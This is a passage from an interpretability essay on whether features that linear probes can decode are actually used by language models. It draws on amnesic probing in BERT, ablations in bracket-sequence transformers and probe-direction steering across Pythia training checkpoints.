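These experiments measure whether a model answers correctly, not how well its predictions fit bigrams. The word paired with an entity is also higher-order structure, since the model has to find the pair earlier in the prompt, so a capacity shift could explain why that word becomes easier to read from the hidden state. Still, the results show that the top answer reveals little about the hidden state, or even about the other scores.

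### Removing a feature

One way to test whether a network uses a feature is to remove the feature from the hidden state and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected the hidden states onto the directions that the probe didn't use, and repeated both steps on the result until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

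Any damage to the hidden states might hurt predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the damaged network the correct labels for the missing property and retrained its output stage. If accuracy recovers, losing that property caused most of the damage.

The first test hid no words from BERT, so the model only had to reproduce words it had already read. It did so with 94% accuracy. Removing information about named-entity labels lowered this to 83%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 93%. Removing information about where phrases start or end slightly improved accuracy, even though linear probes had identified the starts with 85% accuracy and the ends with 83%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule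 one out.

Removing part-of-speech and dependency labels caused much more damage, but later work showed that much of it had little to do with the labels. The original method removed 738 directions for dependency labels, almost all of BERT's 768. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. They also tried more precise methods, including mean projection, which removes one direction per label based on the average hidden state for that label. With these methods, accuracy without dependency labels was 79%, compared with 9% under the original method, and removing equally many random directions made almost no difference. These results support the conclusion that BERT uses the labels,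 but much less than the original figures suggested.

Mean projection won't work for word identity as it stands. With 7,848 lexemes and 4,096 dimensions, removing one direction per lexeme could remove the whole hidden state. But researchers always know which word is at a given position, so they could remove the word's average contribution instead:

h′ = h − (μ_x − μ)

Here μ_x is the average hidden state for word x, and μ is the average for all words. After this change, every word has the same average hidden state. The covariance between the hidden states and the word labels is therefore zero, so a least-squares probe can't predict the word from the hidden states. The hidden states still differ between occurrences of the same word.

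Researchers could apply this to each layer at a series of checkpoints and measure how much the loss rises. As a control, they could subtract vectors of the same lengths in random directions. If probe accuracy fell during training but removing the word still raised the loss by as much, the network would still depend on word identity in that layer, and a capacity shift would be an unlikely cause of the decline.

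### Where the network uses a feature

The result of a removal experiment also depends on the layer. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It doesn't need the depth (the number of brackets currently open), but a linear probe could read the depth from the final layer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values.

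On the harder versions of the task, removing the depth direction from the hidden states didn't lower accuracy. In the standard version, removing the two dimensions most closely related to the distance between brackets had no effect either, though removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. By contrast, blocking attention from a closing position to the matching open bracket in the harder versions lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

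Attention compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others. In another of the paper's experiments, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from these queries and keys, and the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They conclude that attention probably uses the information about depth and distance. Removing that information from the final layer, which the probes read, makes little difference because attention has already found the bracket by then.

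The same could be true of word identity, which the network in the two-token example needed only in its early layers. Testing a single layer could make such a feature look essential or useless, depending on the layer tested. The bracket networks are small, with at most 64 dimensions and one attention head per layer, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

### Pushing along a probe's direction

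Researchers can also steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its hidden state, then check whether the output changes accordingly. Two 2026 studies of Pythia did this throughout training and got very different results.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each, on four types of prompt. The linear probes were almost perfect by step 1,000 in every model. But the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores at first put a pair of examples, one with each label, in the right order only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the end of training, this had risen to 91%. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the answers worse in four early combinations and better in one. About two of the 48 would fall outside the expected range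 by chance alone.

Ravulapalli and Chadha, however, found that steering corrected many of Pythia-1.4B's errors. The table gives the share corrected by steering towards the right answer, towards the probe's answer, and in a random direction.

| Step | Towards right answer | Towards probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

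By step 8,000, the later layers already responded well to steering towards the right answer, so much of the later improvement in probe-guided steering could come from better probe answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that their saved totals can't separate the effect of better probe answers from a change in how strongly the model responds to steering, and that the layer used also differed between checkpoints.

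The strength of the push may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Ravulapalli and Chadha's push was half as long as the hidden state. If the hidden state's 2,048 entries are typically around 1, the hidden state has a length of about 45 and the push about 23. Xun's standard push had a length of 1. As training progressed and models got larger, the hidden states' typical component along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times, so a push of fixed length became relatively weaker. But Xun reports that stronger pushes made no difference over the range tested, and the studies used different tasks, so the length of the push may not be the whole explanation.

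Neither outcome is universal. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's direction from one layer changed a model's behaviour on 18% of the test statements, so at least some probes find directions that affect it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports that pushing hidden states along the average difference between two groups of examples didn't reliably control the output, even though the relevant information was decodable. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), by contrast, adding a vector to the hidden states could make models perform a task even where applying the model's own unembedding to those states didn't reveal the answer. Failing to decode a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network can't use it.

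Both Pythia studies also found faulty files among the public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded the model because some of its checkpoints had identical weights. Researchers who used the model without checking for this could report that a feature had stopped changing when they had only measured the same weights twice.

### The missing cause of the decline

If outputs and hidden states can change separately, we can't predict what a probe will find from worsening n-gram fit. As Pythia's predictions moved away from bigrams during training, lexemes became harder to read, while the associations in Ravulapalli and Chadha's prompts became easier to read. Xun's probes, which tested other features, stayed near their maximum from step 1,000 on.

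But this doesn't explain why lexeme accuracy fell. If the output doesn't depend on a feature, the network can lose that feature without changing its output, but it can also keep it. In the bracket networks, probes could read depth about as well at the end of a 500,000-step run as early in training, although removing depth from the hidden states didn't hurt the network's performance. Even if the lexeme decline is unrelated to n-gram fit, something in the hidden states must have changed to cause it.
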